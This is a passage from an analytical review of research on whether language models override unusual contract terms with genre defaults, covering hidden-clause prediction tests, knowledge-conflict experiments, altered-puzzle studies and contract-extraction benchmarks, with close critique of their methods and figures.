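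### The same questions with no contract, and with the deal reversed

To separate them, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the questions without the contracts. They told the model that the user had failed to attach the document and asked it to infer the answer as best it could from only the contract's title, the dispute and the four options. Accuracy fell from 88 to 68 percent.

Of the researchers' tests, this one comes closest to measuring the genre prior alone, though the dispute and the options also contain hints. The models beat guessing by 43 points from the title and the dispute, and by 63 with the contract. That fits the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular text.

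The two-thirds figure is an average over three very different contracts. Removing the contract didn't lower accuracy at all for the law firm's fee or the bottles, but for the rapper's contract, accuracy dropped to barely above chance. A high score on the first two is therefore no evidence that the models used the document, so a test of reading needs a run without it.

In another variation, the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side and left the questions and options unchanged. Accuracy was 60 percent. The paper doesn't state which answer counted as correct for a rewritten contract, and the result means very different things depending on which it was.

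What a score of 60 percent on the reversed deals means depends on which answers the researchers counted as correct. Without a contract, the models gave the original answer 68 percent of the time. If the correct answer was the one that fits the rewritten deal, a model relying on genre alone could score at most 32 percent, so a score of 60 would show that the text changed many answers. If the researchers kept the original answers as the key, the models still gave the original answer 60 percent of the time, although the contract now supported a different answer. The text would then have had very little effect, since 60 percent is only slightly below the 68 percent without a contract.

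The answers were more likely scored against the rewritten deal than the original. Arbel and Hoffman call 60 percent their working estimate for "deals written against the grain", which makes sense only if correct answers fit the unusual deal. They also write that the models' predictions changed with the text. Even so, they describe the models as "excessively obstinate", and if the rewritten deal was the standard, about four in ten answers were wrong. The right answers are also less certain than for the original contracts, because no parties signed the rewritten ones and the researchers drafted them with a model's help.

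Another test checked whether models were exploiting the multiple-choice format. Three models judged which party should win a dispute for 145 recent agreements from filings with the US securities regulator. In an initial set of sixty agreements, the models were right 76 percent of the time when given only the description of the dispute and 82 percent when also given the contract, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

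The researchers then looked at hard disputes, defined for each model as those the other two mostly got wrong without the contract. On these, the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent. The gain seems to support their conclusion that the text affects the models' answers, but 49 percent is no better than chance. Without the contract, the models' expectations favored the wrong party about three times in four, and the rest of the contract only cancelled that bias. The analysis was also exploratory, and when the researchers tried to identify hard disputes in advance, they succeeded once and failed once.

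The models also wrote out the missing clause in their own words, and GPT 5.6 graded the results. Their accuracy was 53 percent when they saw only the description of the dispute and 61 percent when they also saw the rest of the contract, so most of what they could write about the clause came from somewhere other than the contract.

### Usual and unusual terms in 119 filings

Three contracts are too few to compare usual terms with unusual ones, but the 119 commercial contracts mentioned earlier, nearly all from 2025 and 2026 filings, are enough. Arbel and Hoffman again offered four possible answers for each hidden clause. Each of the six models answered once per contract, and 87 percent of the 714 answers were correct. Individual models scored between 84 and 92 percent.

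Memorised text can't explain these scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, and companies filed 112 of the contracts after that. The two models did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

Accuracy varied widely by document type. It was 98 percent for promissory notes and 95 percent for credit facilities, which follow market standards closely, but 76 percent for employment agreements and 61 percent for indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate. Looser writing seems harder still. *What am I missing here?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could restore sentences removed from short stories, recipes and Wikipedia articles, and found that they did poorly on the less structured kinds of text. Its numbers aren't comparable with the contract results because it tested older models and scored their sentences against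 the originals. The contrast still suggests that contracts are predictable because they are so standardised.

Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the 119 deleted clauses into those that matched the market or legal default and those that departed from it. The six models were right 93.6 percent of the time on default terms and 59.8 percent of the time on atypical ones.

The two rates and the overall average imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses were atypical, so reclassifying even one would noticeably change the result. If the sorting model had put one of the clauses that every model missed among the defaults, the rate for atypical clauses would have been almost 63 instead of 59.8. The sorting may also widen the gap, because a language model probably shares many expectations with the six it was helping to assess, and may label a clause atypical for the same reason that they fail to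 predict it. The researchers call the split suggestive, which seems right.

The models were clearly doing more than reciting defaults, but their overall accuracy barely shows it. A program that knew every default and always gave it would be right on about 97 of the 119 contracts, or 82 percent, which is only slightly below the models' 87 percent. The models' use of the particular contract is plain in their accuracy on the atypical terms, where that program would score close to zero and guessing would score 25 percent.

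Errors were also concentrated, with fifteen contracts producing about three-quarters of them and all six models right on 87 others. A model-assisted check classified all five clauses that no model predicted, including the free right to sublicense, as reversing a usual term. If those five are among the 22 atypical clauses, as the check implies, accuracy on the other 17 was about 77 percent. The 59.8 percent average therefore combines five clauses that no model predicted with a majority that the models could mostly work out from the rest of the contract.

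The models tended to make the same errors. On five contracts, all six models were wrong. They all chose the same wrong answer on two of these, and at least four agreed on each of the other three. Across the whole set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. Shared templates would produce this pattern, since developers train their models on much the same public text. Badly written questions or a misleading passage elsewhere in the contract would also produce it. Either way, agreement between models is weak evidence about an unusual term, and the researchers advise against treating even unanimous agreement as decisive in such cases.

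### What a visible clause has to overcome

The clause was missing in all of these experiments, so Arbel and Hoffman measured only the prior odds, including whatever the rest of the contract adds to them. They did not measure the likelihood ratio, which depends on how well a model reads the clause when it is present.

The prior odds still indicate where overrides are likely. Suppose a model gives the true but unusual term a probability of 60 percent when the clause is hidden. Once the clause is visible, even the careless reader, who misreads one clause in ten, should be more than 90 percent sure of the term. If the hidden-clause probability is 1 percent, the careful reader, who misreads one clause in a hundred, ends up at even odds, and the careless reader at 8 percent.

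The scores on the 119 contracts are shares of correct answers, not probabilities of this kind, so they can't go directly into the formula. But they suggest that models need little evidence from the text to answer correctly about most atypical terms, and a great deal for a few. If models do override visible text, the errors should therefore cluster on clauses like the free right to sublicense, which no model predicted. A tester who samples clauses at random will find very few of these.

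## What models do when a text contradicts what they learned

The hidden-clause tests measured what models predict. Since 2021, researchers have also tested what models do when text in the prompt contradicts what the models learned in training. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Most of these tests use trivia questions, so they measure something close to template override but not exactly the same.

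### Changing the answer in the text

In the standard experiment, a researcher asks a model a question without any text and records the answer. The researcher then alters a passage so that it supports a different answer, puts it in the prompt and asks again. The usual summary of the results is the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

The ratio counts only answers that match either the passage or what the model learned. It is 0 if all of those answers match the passage and 1 if none do.

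In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

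In one experiment, researchers further trained versions of T5, an early language model, on different sets of questions, then tested them on texts that contradicted what they had learned. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the learned answer instead of the one in the text up to 20 percent of the time. The version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger models relied on memory more than smaller ones. The rates were highest on questions the models had already seen in training, so the experiment partly measured how well they had memorised the answers.

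Training also affects how much a model relies on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied a model trained on many passages per question. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and below 8.5 percent on another trivia dataset. The model relied on memory more when fewer of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

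Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, thought that the swapped names made models keep their learned answers. If London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the rest of the text still supports the old answer, for example by mentioning the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer, with invented supporting details. When the prompt contained two passages for the false answer and none for the old one, the memorization ratio on a set of trivia questions was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions).

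The models behaved very differently when the prompt contained one passage for each answer. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4 percent, and to about 80 percent for questions about the most popular subjects. When two passages supported the new answer and only one supported the old, GPT-4 still kept the old answer about half the time.

### How far the text departs from the expected answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each document to varying degrees. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved dates by up to a century.

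One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference gives as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It followed the document when the stated dose was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the stated dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the whole set, models followed the text less when its value was further from the correct one, and when they had given their own answer a high probability.

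Wu and colleagues count it as a success when a model rejects a wrong document, but with a contract, the same behaviour would mean overriding the contract's terms with what the model had learned. Claude Opus did best on their measures, partly because it kept its own correct answer 58.5 percent of the time when the document was wrong, compared with 32.7 percent for GPT-4o.

Another part of their data is closer to the contract case. When the document was unaltered and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their answer only 4 to 7 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but many of those wrong answers were probably weak guesses about obscure facts, and a model may be much surer that a licence caps liability at one year's fees.

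The three sets of results seem to disagree mainly because the materials differ. Longpre and colleagues used models that had often learned the answers in training, and passages that still contained evidence for those answers. Xie and colleagues removed that evidence. The averages in *ClashEval* include documents with tenfold overdoses.

The passages with swapped names resemble a negotiated contract more closely than the fluent passages do, even though the swaps look like a flaw in the experiment. In a negotiated contract, most of the clauses around an unusual cap would also suit an ordinary one. The resemblance is partial because a high cap is compatible with an ordinary notice clause, whereas the Washington Monument is not in London. Still, a tester who rewrites a whole contract to suit an unusual term will probably find fewer overrides than one who changes a single clause.

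### One false sentence and five models

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier researchers treated three different situations as one. If a model is given a single text and nothing has prompted its own answer, the quality of the text matters most. If the model has already given its own answer, whether it follows the text depends on how well it learned the fact. An explicit instruction about which source to use can outweigh both.

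The study used 450 trivia questions, mostly about films, books and their makers, in three bands of popularity. The prompt contained one blunt false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. In a second version, the model first answered the question without the false sentence. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message said that a new source disagreed.

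| Model | Followed the sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always accepted the false sentence when it came alone, even for well-known facts. When they had first given their own answer, they rejected the false sentence for more than a quarter of the well-known facts. Telling GPT-5.5 its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence made almost no difference. DeepSeek V3's rates are low partly because about a quarter of its replies were evasive and gave neither answer.

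A smaller run with 100 questions varied only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8 percent.

The study has a single author and covers one kind of question. It didn't compare fluent texts with clumsy ones, so its claim about text quality rests on the earlier papers. The results are from May 2026 and don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, they are strong evidence that the commercial models of early 2026 would answer according to a short, direct statement that contradicts what they learned.

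The effect of a previous answer could matter in ordinary use, for example when a customer asks a model what liability caps are normal and then pastes in the licence. Unlike in the experiment, the model's first answer would be about licences in general, so it would not strictly contradict the document. But nobody would tell the model that the licence departs from the usual cap.

### The same text under different tasks

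Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a much larger effect of conflict than the single-sentence tests suggest. For each model, they collected facts that it gave consistently across several phrasings of the question. They paired each fact with a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For instance, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

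With the same passages, the effect of a conflict depended on the task. It made little difference when models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. When they had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its knowledge. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on the absurd passages than on the ones that agreed with its knowledge.

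That is hard to reconcile with the results for the models that followed a false sentence almost every time under a similar instruction. The texts in *Task Matters* were whole passages, some of them ridiculous, and the models had to write an explanation before choosing an answer. Any of these differences could have made the models rely more on their own knowledge, but neither study isolated them. The copying result suggests that finding the right sentence was not the main difficulty. A model could therefore copy a contract's liability clause correctly and still answer incorrectly when asked how much the licensee can recover.

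The effect of plausibility also depended on the task. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. When models were supposed to follow the passage, they were not consistently more accurate with plausible contradictions than with absurd ones. The evidence is mixed, because *ClashEval*, which altered texts by different amounts, suggests that models are more likely to follow a plausible text. An unusual contract term is nearly always a plausible contradiction, because the parties agreed to it.

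A model's own knowledge can also distort its grading of other answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare answers with a reference. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The graded answer agreed, but it also repeated the passage's absurd advice to apply motor oil to the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between two humans. A model grading answers about contracts might similarly reject a correct report of an unusual term.

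### Habits in code

Computer code resembles a genre template more closely than a single fact does, because programmers solve common problems in much the same way each time and models learn those habits.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked three small Llama 3 models to write short Python programs. They then told each model that a function it had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and asked for the program again. The models mostly kept using the function. They complied least when told that a basic operator was deprecated, the least plausible change.

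The same models mostly followed false statements about who had won Olympic events, though not about the capitals of countries. This suggests that habits are harder to displace than obscure facts, but the comparison is imperfect. Repeating a name from the prompt is easier than applying a new rule throughout a program, and an instruction about a function is not quite the same as a fact in a document. The largest of these models also had only 8 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial models.

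### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Altered puzzles test whether a model still gives the familiar solution after the problem has changed. The text doesn't state the new answer, so the model has to notice the change and work out what follows.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level, and made a small change to each. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Each change had to alter the solution method, because models cope well when only the numbers change.

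| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered problems with no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 13.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 86.0% | 24.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 5.6% |

The models might have treated the changes as typos and answered the usual question. To check this, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. On the altered problems, o1's score rose from 29.9 to 41.0 percent, but the average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to about 47 points. Mistaking the changes for typos therefore explains at most some of the errors. GPT-4o graded the answers and may have rejected a few that were correct but unexpected, though hardly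 enough to explain a gap that large.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, and the usual answer is that the river is frozen. In the altered version, the day is hot and rainy. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. On the altered versions, human graders scored OpenAI's o3 at 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4 percent and GPT-4o at 29.5 percent.

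The scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were the familiar solution. Some of the altered puzzles are also strange enough for a careful reader to miss the intended answer. For example, in the multiple-choice version of the river puzzle, the choice is between the river being frozen and the dog being bald.

The two studies differ on whether reasoning at length before answering helps a model. On the altered school problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with its long reasoning switched on than without it. On the classic puzzles, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning, but the two models also differ in other ways.

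These scores come from models released between 2024 and mid-2025. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the percentages may no longer hold. They still show that a strong model could solve a standard problem and then fail on an easier one that looked like it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) connects such errors with a weakness in what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response when the situation calls for another.

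### From a blunt sentence to a clause in a contract

The evidence so far supports two different predictions about contracts. The single-sentence tests suggest that models will rarely override a contract's text with what they learned. A model also has no stored answer about the cap in a private licence it has never seen, only an expectation based on the genre. The puzzle tests, however, suggest that a familiar pattern is enough to produce the wrong answer, even when the text is short and the change is easy to see.

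The two predictions may apply to different terms. "The licensor's liability may not exceed three times the annual fees" answers a question about the cap almost word for word, like the blunt sentence about the film director. The exception that lets the licensee warn its customers is more like the changed word in the problem about the cars, because the rest of the confidentiality clause looks ordinary and the model has to notice the exception and apply it. If this comparison is right, models should make more omissions than substitutions on terms they can read. None of the conflict experiments tested that directly.

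There is less evidence about length. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the altered document less often and gave more answers that matched neither the document nor what they had learned. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models are less faithful to long texts and use direct, assertive ones more. Contracts are long, and their exceptions are often indirect. The low memorization ratios with many passages don't contradict this, because those passages often repeated the answer, whereas a contract may state an exception only once.

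Augenstein's group also compared artificial conflicts with documents that people had retrieved to check real claims. Conflicts were rarer in the real documents, and so were cases in which a text pushed the model away from the answer the text supported. Artificial tests therefore exaggerate how often models override a document. But real contracts contain atypical terms, and an average over all documents is weak evidence of how models handle those terms.

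Her group also found that models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or that people dispute. A liability cap resembles the changeable kind, since a model has learned different caps from different contracts, so the model's answer might be harder to correct. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a measure of change, and found none. The questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, so both results may be right.

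A model can also apply a true statement to the wrong case. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions and six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. One type of question asked for a state's minimum wage on a certain date, and the prompt might contain the correct wage for a different year. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without any accompanying text, a true statement about the wrong year, place or person led to the wrong answer in 29.3 percent of cases, compared with 75.4 percent for a false statement about the right one.

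Adding a passage with the correct answer reduced these rates to 0.9 and 21.0 percent. The false statements misled the models in 38.1 percent of cases when they came before the correct passage and 3.9 percent when they came after it. In a separate check on 200 questions, the models correctly judged 62.4 percent of the true but inapplicable statements to be inapplicable, but still chose the wrong answer on 20.3 percent of the ones they had judged correctly.

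Contracts often give different rules for different cases, such as a general liability cap and a higher one for data breaches. A model that sees only the general cap may apply it to a breach, and this error is easy to mistake for an override. The tests suggest that the error would be much less common if the prompt also included the clause on breaches. However, the tests used small models and texts that each made a single claim, so the benefit could be smaller in a long contract.

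### When the text has no answer

A model can insert something a text lacks even when the text doesn't contradict what the model learned. The nearest parallel in these experiments is the set of altered school problems that have no solution. No model scored above 15 percent on them, and the models usually invented a solution. The example licence has no clause on termination for convenience, and a model asked whether the licensee can leave early might similarly assume that the contract contains an answer.

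An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests the opposite. They asked ChatGPT questions it had a firm answer to, but gave it only irrelevant passages and included "uncertain" among the choices. With one passage, it chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time and gave the answer it had learned only 9.8 percent of the time. With three passages, it gave the learned answer 5.9 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model, also rarely gave the learned answer, but more than 90 percent of the time it took an irrelevant answer from the passages.

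The wording of the task may explain much of the difference. ChatGPT had an explicit way to decline, whereas a school problem strongly implies that it has a solution. Most questions about contracts have a similar implication. For example, "How much notice must the licensee give to leave early?" implies that the licensee may leave early. Asking "Does the licence let the licensee leave early, or does it not address the point?" avoids that assumption. If the school problems are a good guide, models should insert more clauses when answering the first question than the second.

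## Errors when the clause is on the page

In *LegalHalluLens* (June 2026), Yadav and Gurugubelli measured how often models misreport real contracts that they have in full, something trivia questions and altered puzzles can't show. They used all 510 contracts in CUAD, where experts had already marked the passages that belong to 41 types of clause, such as caps on liability, non-compete clauses and governing law.

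Yadav and Gurugubelli gave each of four models a whole contract and told it to use nothing else. For every clause type, the model had to copy out all the relevant passages, including exceptions and cross-references, or mark the type as absent. Three runs per model gave 249,252 answers. The researchers first checked whether the model agreed with the experts that a clause was present. Where both had found one, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the extracted text with the experts' and judged whether it was right.

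| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses missed | Wrong content, all found clauses | Numeric clauses | Obligations and rights | Dates and periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 35.1% |

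The first column and the other error rates measure different things, and both have explanations that don't involve a genre template. The figures don't mean that half of all extracted clauses are wrong, an error rate that would make these models unusable for contract review.

### Clauses that the experts did not find

The rates in the table imply that the experts found about 13 of the 41 clause types in an average contract and that the other 28 were absent. Gemini 3 Flash therefore reported about five clauses per contract that weren't there. Llama 3.3 70B reported only about two, but it also missed 52.8 percent of the numeric clauses that were present.

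These extra clauses are insertions only if the models made up the text. A model could also have copied a real passage and filed it under the wrong heading. The prompt includes guidance against this mistake, such as a note that a clause excluding certain kinds of damages without stating a maximum is usually not a cap on liability. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the clauses that both sides had found, so the published rates don't separate invented text from misfiled text. Searching each contract for the text the model returned would separate most cases.

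If templates cause these errors, models should report absent clauses more often when the clause type is common. Yadav and Gurugubelli don't break the rate down by clause type, so their results can't confirm or refute this.

A model may also lean towards answering yes. For *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) wrote a program that generates short statutes out of nonsense words, so no model could know what such statutes usually provide. One statute defined a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and defined those two words in separate subsections. Given one fact about a person, GPT-3 had to decide whether a certain subsection applied to her.

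On the simplest statutes, GPT-3 was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 9,000 runs with nonsense words it made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it applied a subsection that did not apply. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its score on the simplest statutes to 100 percent. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the rates no longer matter much, but the experiment shows that a model can "find" provisions that aren't there even when no genre suggests them.

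*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) provides a cleaner measure of insertion. It pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, for example that some obligations survive termination. Each pair is labeled according to whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention the point. *HARDEN* (2026) explains that the "not mentioned" label exists because readers must not fill in absent terms from legal custom.

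Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, gave this task to recent models with the full agreement in the prompt. One part of the study used one statement for each of 93 agreements and asked about it twelve times. In 42 cases, the agreement did not address the statement. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised this in 85 percent of its answers, compared with 60 percent for Jev, a cheaper model from TypeSafe AI that picks from fixed options.

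On 13 of the 42 agreements, Jev gave the same wrong answer all twelve times. It answered that the agreement contradicted the statement in eight cases and supported it in five. Insertion would produce repeated errors like these, where the agreement doesn't address the statement, but the errors need not come from the genre. If an agreement doesn't mention copying, a model may reason that the recipient has no right to copy, which is a legal inference (perhaps a bad one) rather than a remembered clause. Checking whether the wrong answers match the usual answer for each statement could tell the two apart, but Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

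Models have also given answers that a single clause doesn't support. In *Answering Questions in Stages*, Roegiest and Chitta (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo answer questions about roughly 200 clauses by choosing from a list of options. One question asked what the parties must do on a change of control (a change in who owns or runs one of them). When a clause only defined the term, the models consistently chose an option other than "lacks sufficient information." Roegiest and Chitta don't count these cases separately. Overall, with their standard prompt, GPT-4o picked exactly the right set of answers to this question 47 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 55 percent.

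### Wrong numbers or different excerpts

The other main result of *LegalHalluLens* is that models misreported the content of 66.8 to 74.3 percent of the numeric clauses they found. Yadav and Gurugubelli believe that learned values, such as a usual cap of $5 million, caused these errors. If they are right, this would be the strongest existing evidence of substitution.

They argue that the errors persisted even though the prompt contained detailed notes on the numeric clauses. But the notes only define which clauses count as a cap or a minimum commitment, so they could not have corrected a wrong amount. There was also no run without the notes for comparison.

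The pattern across categories fits the explanation poorly too. Clauses on obligations and rights were wrong about as often as numeric ones, though most of them have no usual amount that a model could substitute. The category with the fewest errors includes renewal terms, notice periods and warranty periods, and these do have usual values. (The same category includes the dates on which contracts start and end, which don't. The average of 29 to 35 percent could hide a higher rate for notice periods.)

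A simpler explanation is how Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. It received the model's text and the passage that the experts had marked, but not the contract. It was instructed to reject an answer if either text included an exception or condition that the other lacked, while the models it judged were instructed to return every exception and cross-reference.

Suppose the example licence capped liability at three times the annual fees in one sentence and removed the cap for fraud in the next. If the experts had marked only the first sentence, a model that correctly returned both would count as wrong.

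This could explain many of the errors. The judge labeled between 62 and 71 percent of the contradictions "scope", meaning roughly that the two texts covered different things. For GPT-5.2, another 26 percent were added or missing conditions, which leaves at most 12 percent for everything else, including wrong numbers. Only five of the 41 clause types are numeric, so the wrong numbers could still be concentrated there. But Yadav and Gurugubelli don't report how often the judge labeled contradictions in those clauses "numeric", which they would need to support their explanation.

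Yadav and Gurugubelli's breakdown of the obligation clauses suggests the same thing. On average, the four models got 88.6 percent of clauses on services after termination wrong, compared with 42.7 percent of clauses on termination for convenience. Clauses on services after termination tend to be long and scattered through a contract, so two careful readers could easily mark different passages. Yadav and Gurugubelli point out that long clauses also give a model more to get wrong, and their data can't separate the two effects. A debate procedure they tried as a remedy hardly changed the number of content errors. They blame learned values shared by all the agents in the debate, but a mismatch with the excerpts would have produced the same result.

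The test suggested earlier, changing only the number in each cap, would show whether learned values or the excerpts cause the errors, provided the grader checked that number against the contract itself. If learned values are the cause, the errors should cluster on the unusual caps, whereas if the excerpts are, most of the errors should disappear from usual and unusual caps alike.

Until someone runs that test, the figures for numeric clauses are best understood as rates of disagreement with the experts' excerpts. Template override may explain some of the disagreement, but possibly not much.

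### Adding conditions and dropping them

Yadav and Gurugubelli also measured whether models tend to add conditions to a clause or leave them out. Their index uses two of the judge's labels:

direction index = (% of contradicted clauses with an added condition − % with a missing condition) / 100

A positive score means that a model mostly adds conditions, and a negative score means that it mostly drops them. GPT-5.2 scored +0.161 and Qwen3-32B scored −0.202, a difference far too large to be chance, although their overall rates of wrong content were almost the same (51.8 and 52.1 percent). Llama 3.3 70B also mostly dropped conditions (−0.190), and Gemini 3 Flash was close to balanced (−0.024).

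Converting the percentages to counts shows how equal totals can hide opposite errors:

| Of every 1,000 clauses found | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 518 | 521 |
| With an added condition | 109 | 18 |
| With a missing condition | 25 | 123 |
| With another error, mostly of scope | 384 | 380 |

Every contradiction counts once toward the total, whatever its kind. GPT-5.2 happens to add about as many conditions as Qwen leaves out, so their totals match.

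Yadav and Gurugubelli don't explain why the two models differ. The difference may come from how much text each model copies. A model that returns long passages will include conditions outside the experts' excerpt, while one that returns short passages will leave out conditions inside it. Comparing the lengths of the extracted passages would test this. A shared genre template is an unlikely reason, because it should push both models in the same direction.

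The label for missing conditions is also more reliable than the label for "added" ones. The experts took their excerpts from the contract, so a condition that is in the excerpt but missing from the model's answer is in the contract. An "added" condition may also be in the contract, outside the excerpt. The index therefore gives reasonable evidence that Qwen3-32B left out a stated condition in about one of every eight clauses it found, and that GPT-5.2 did so in about one of every forty. It gives much weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 invents conditions.

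*LegalHalluLens* doesn't show whether the lost conditions were unusual, since nobody sorted them into common and rare ones.

### The usual answer with and without the contract

Every non-disclosure agreement comes with the same 17 statements, so one can find the usual answer to each statement and measure how often that answer would be correct if given without reading the agreement. CUAD does not allow this comparison.

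The correct label can often be predicted without reading the agreement. On the test set, always choosing the most common label is right in 46.3 percent of cases, according to *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026). A lookup that predicts the label from the statement alone, which is close to a pure genre prior, is right in 65.9 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on the test set's 123 agreements with the full text in the prompt. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 83.2 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.8. The weakest, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored 74.2 percent. Reading the agreement therefore added between 8 and 17 points over knowing the usual answer.

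That small gain doesn't show that the models were reciting the usual answer. They may have read the agreements well and disagreed with the annotators about what counts as a contradiction or a mention. In 2021, Koreeda and Manning reached 87.5 percent with BERT-large, a far smaller and older model, after training it on 423 of the labelled agreements. It probably did better because it had learned the annotators' conventions.

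A better test of override compares agreements where a statement has its usual answer with agreements where it has the less common one. Koreeda and Manning did this for statements whose answer can depend on an exception. For instance, non-disclosure agreements often forbid the recipient to share information with anyone "except its employees", so the exception reverses the rule for employees.

| Agreements | BERT-large correct on the usual answer | BERT-large correct on the less common answer |
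|---|---|---|
| No exception within the relevant sentence | 91% | 77% |
| Exception within the relevant sentence | 92% | 40% |
| No exception elsewhere in the agreement | 98% | 72% |
| Exception elsewhere in the agreement | 90% | 0% |

Exceptions caused few errors when the agreement gave the usual answer, but many when it did not. The model had learned the usual answers from the training agreements and seems to have fallen back on them when the text became complicated. The altered puzzles suggested the same weakness.

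Of the results on contracts that models could read, this one looks most like a template override. But the less common answers were very rare, with at most about nine cases where the exception was in the same sentence and four where it was elsewhere. Koreeda and Manning don't report whether the wrong answers were the usual ones. And BERT-large can process only 512 tokens at a time, so it processed most agreements in pieces, and a rule and a distant exception were not always in the same piece. Current models don't have that problem, and the comparison would be easy to repeat with them because the agreements and labels are public.

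### Explicit departures from the usual

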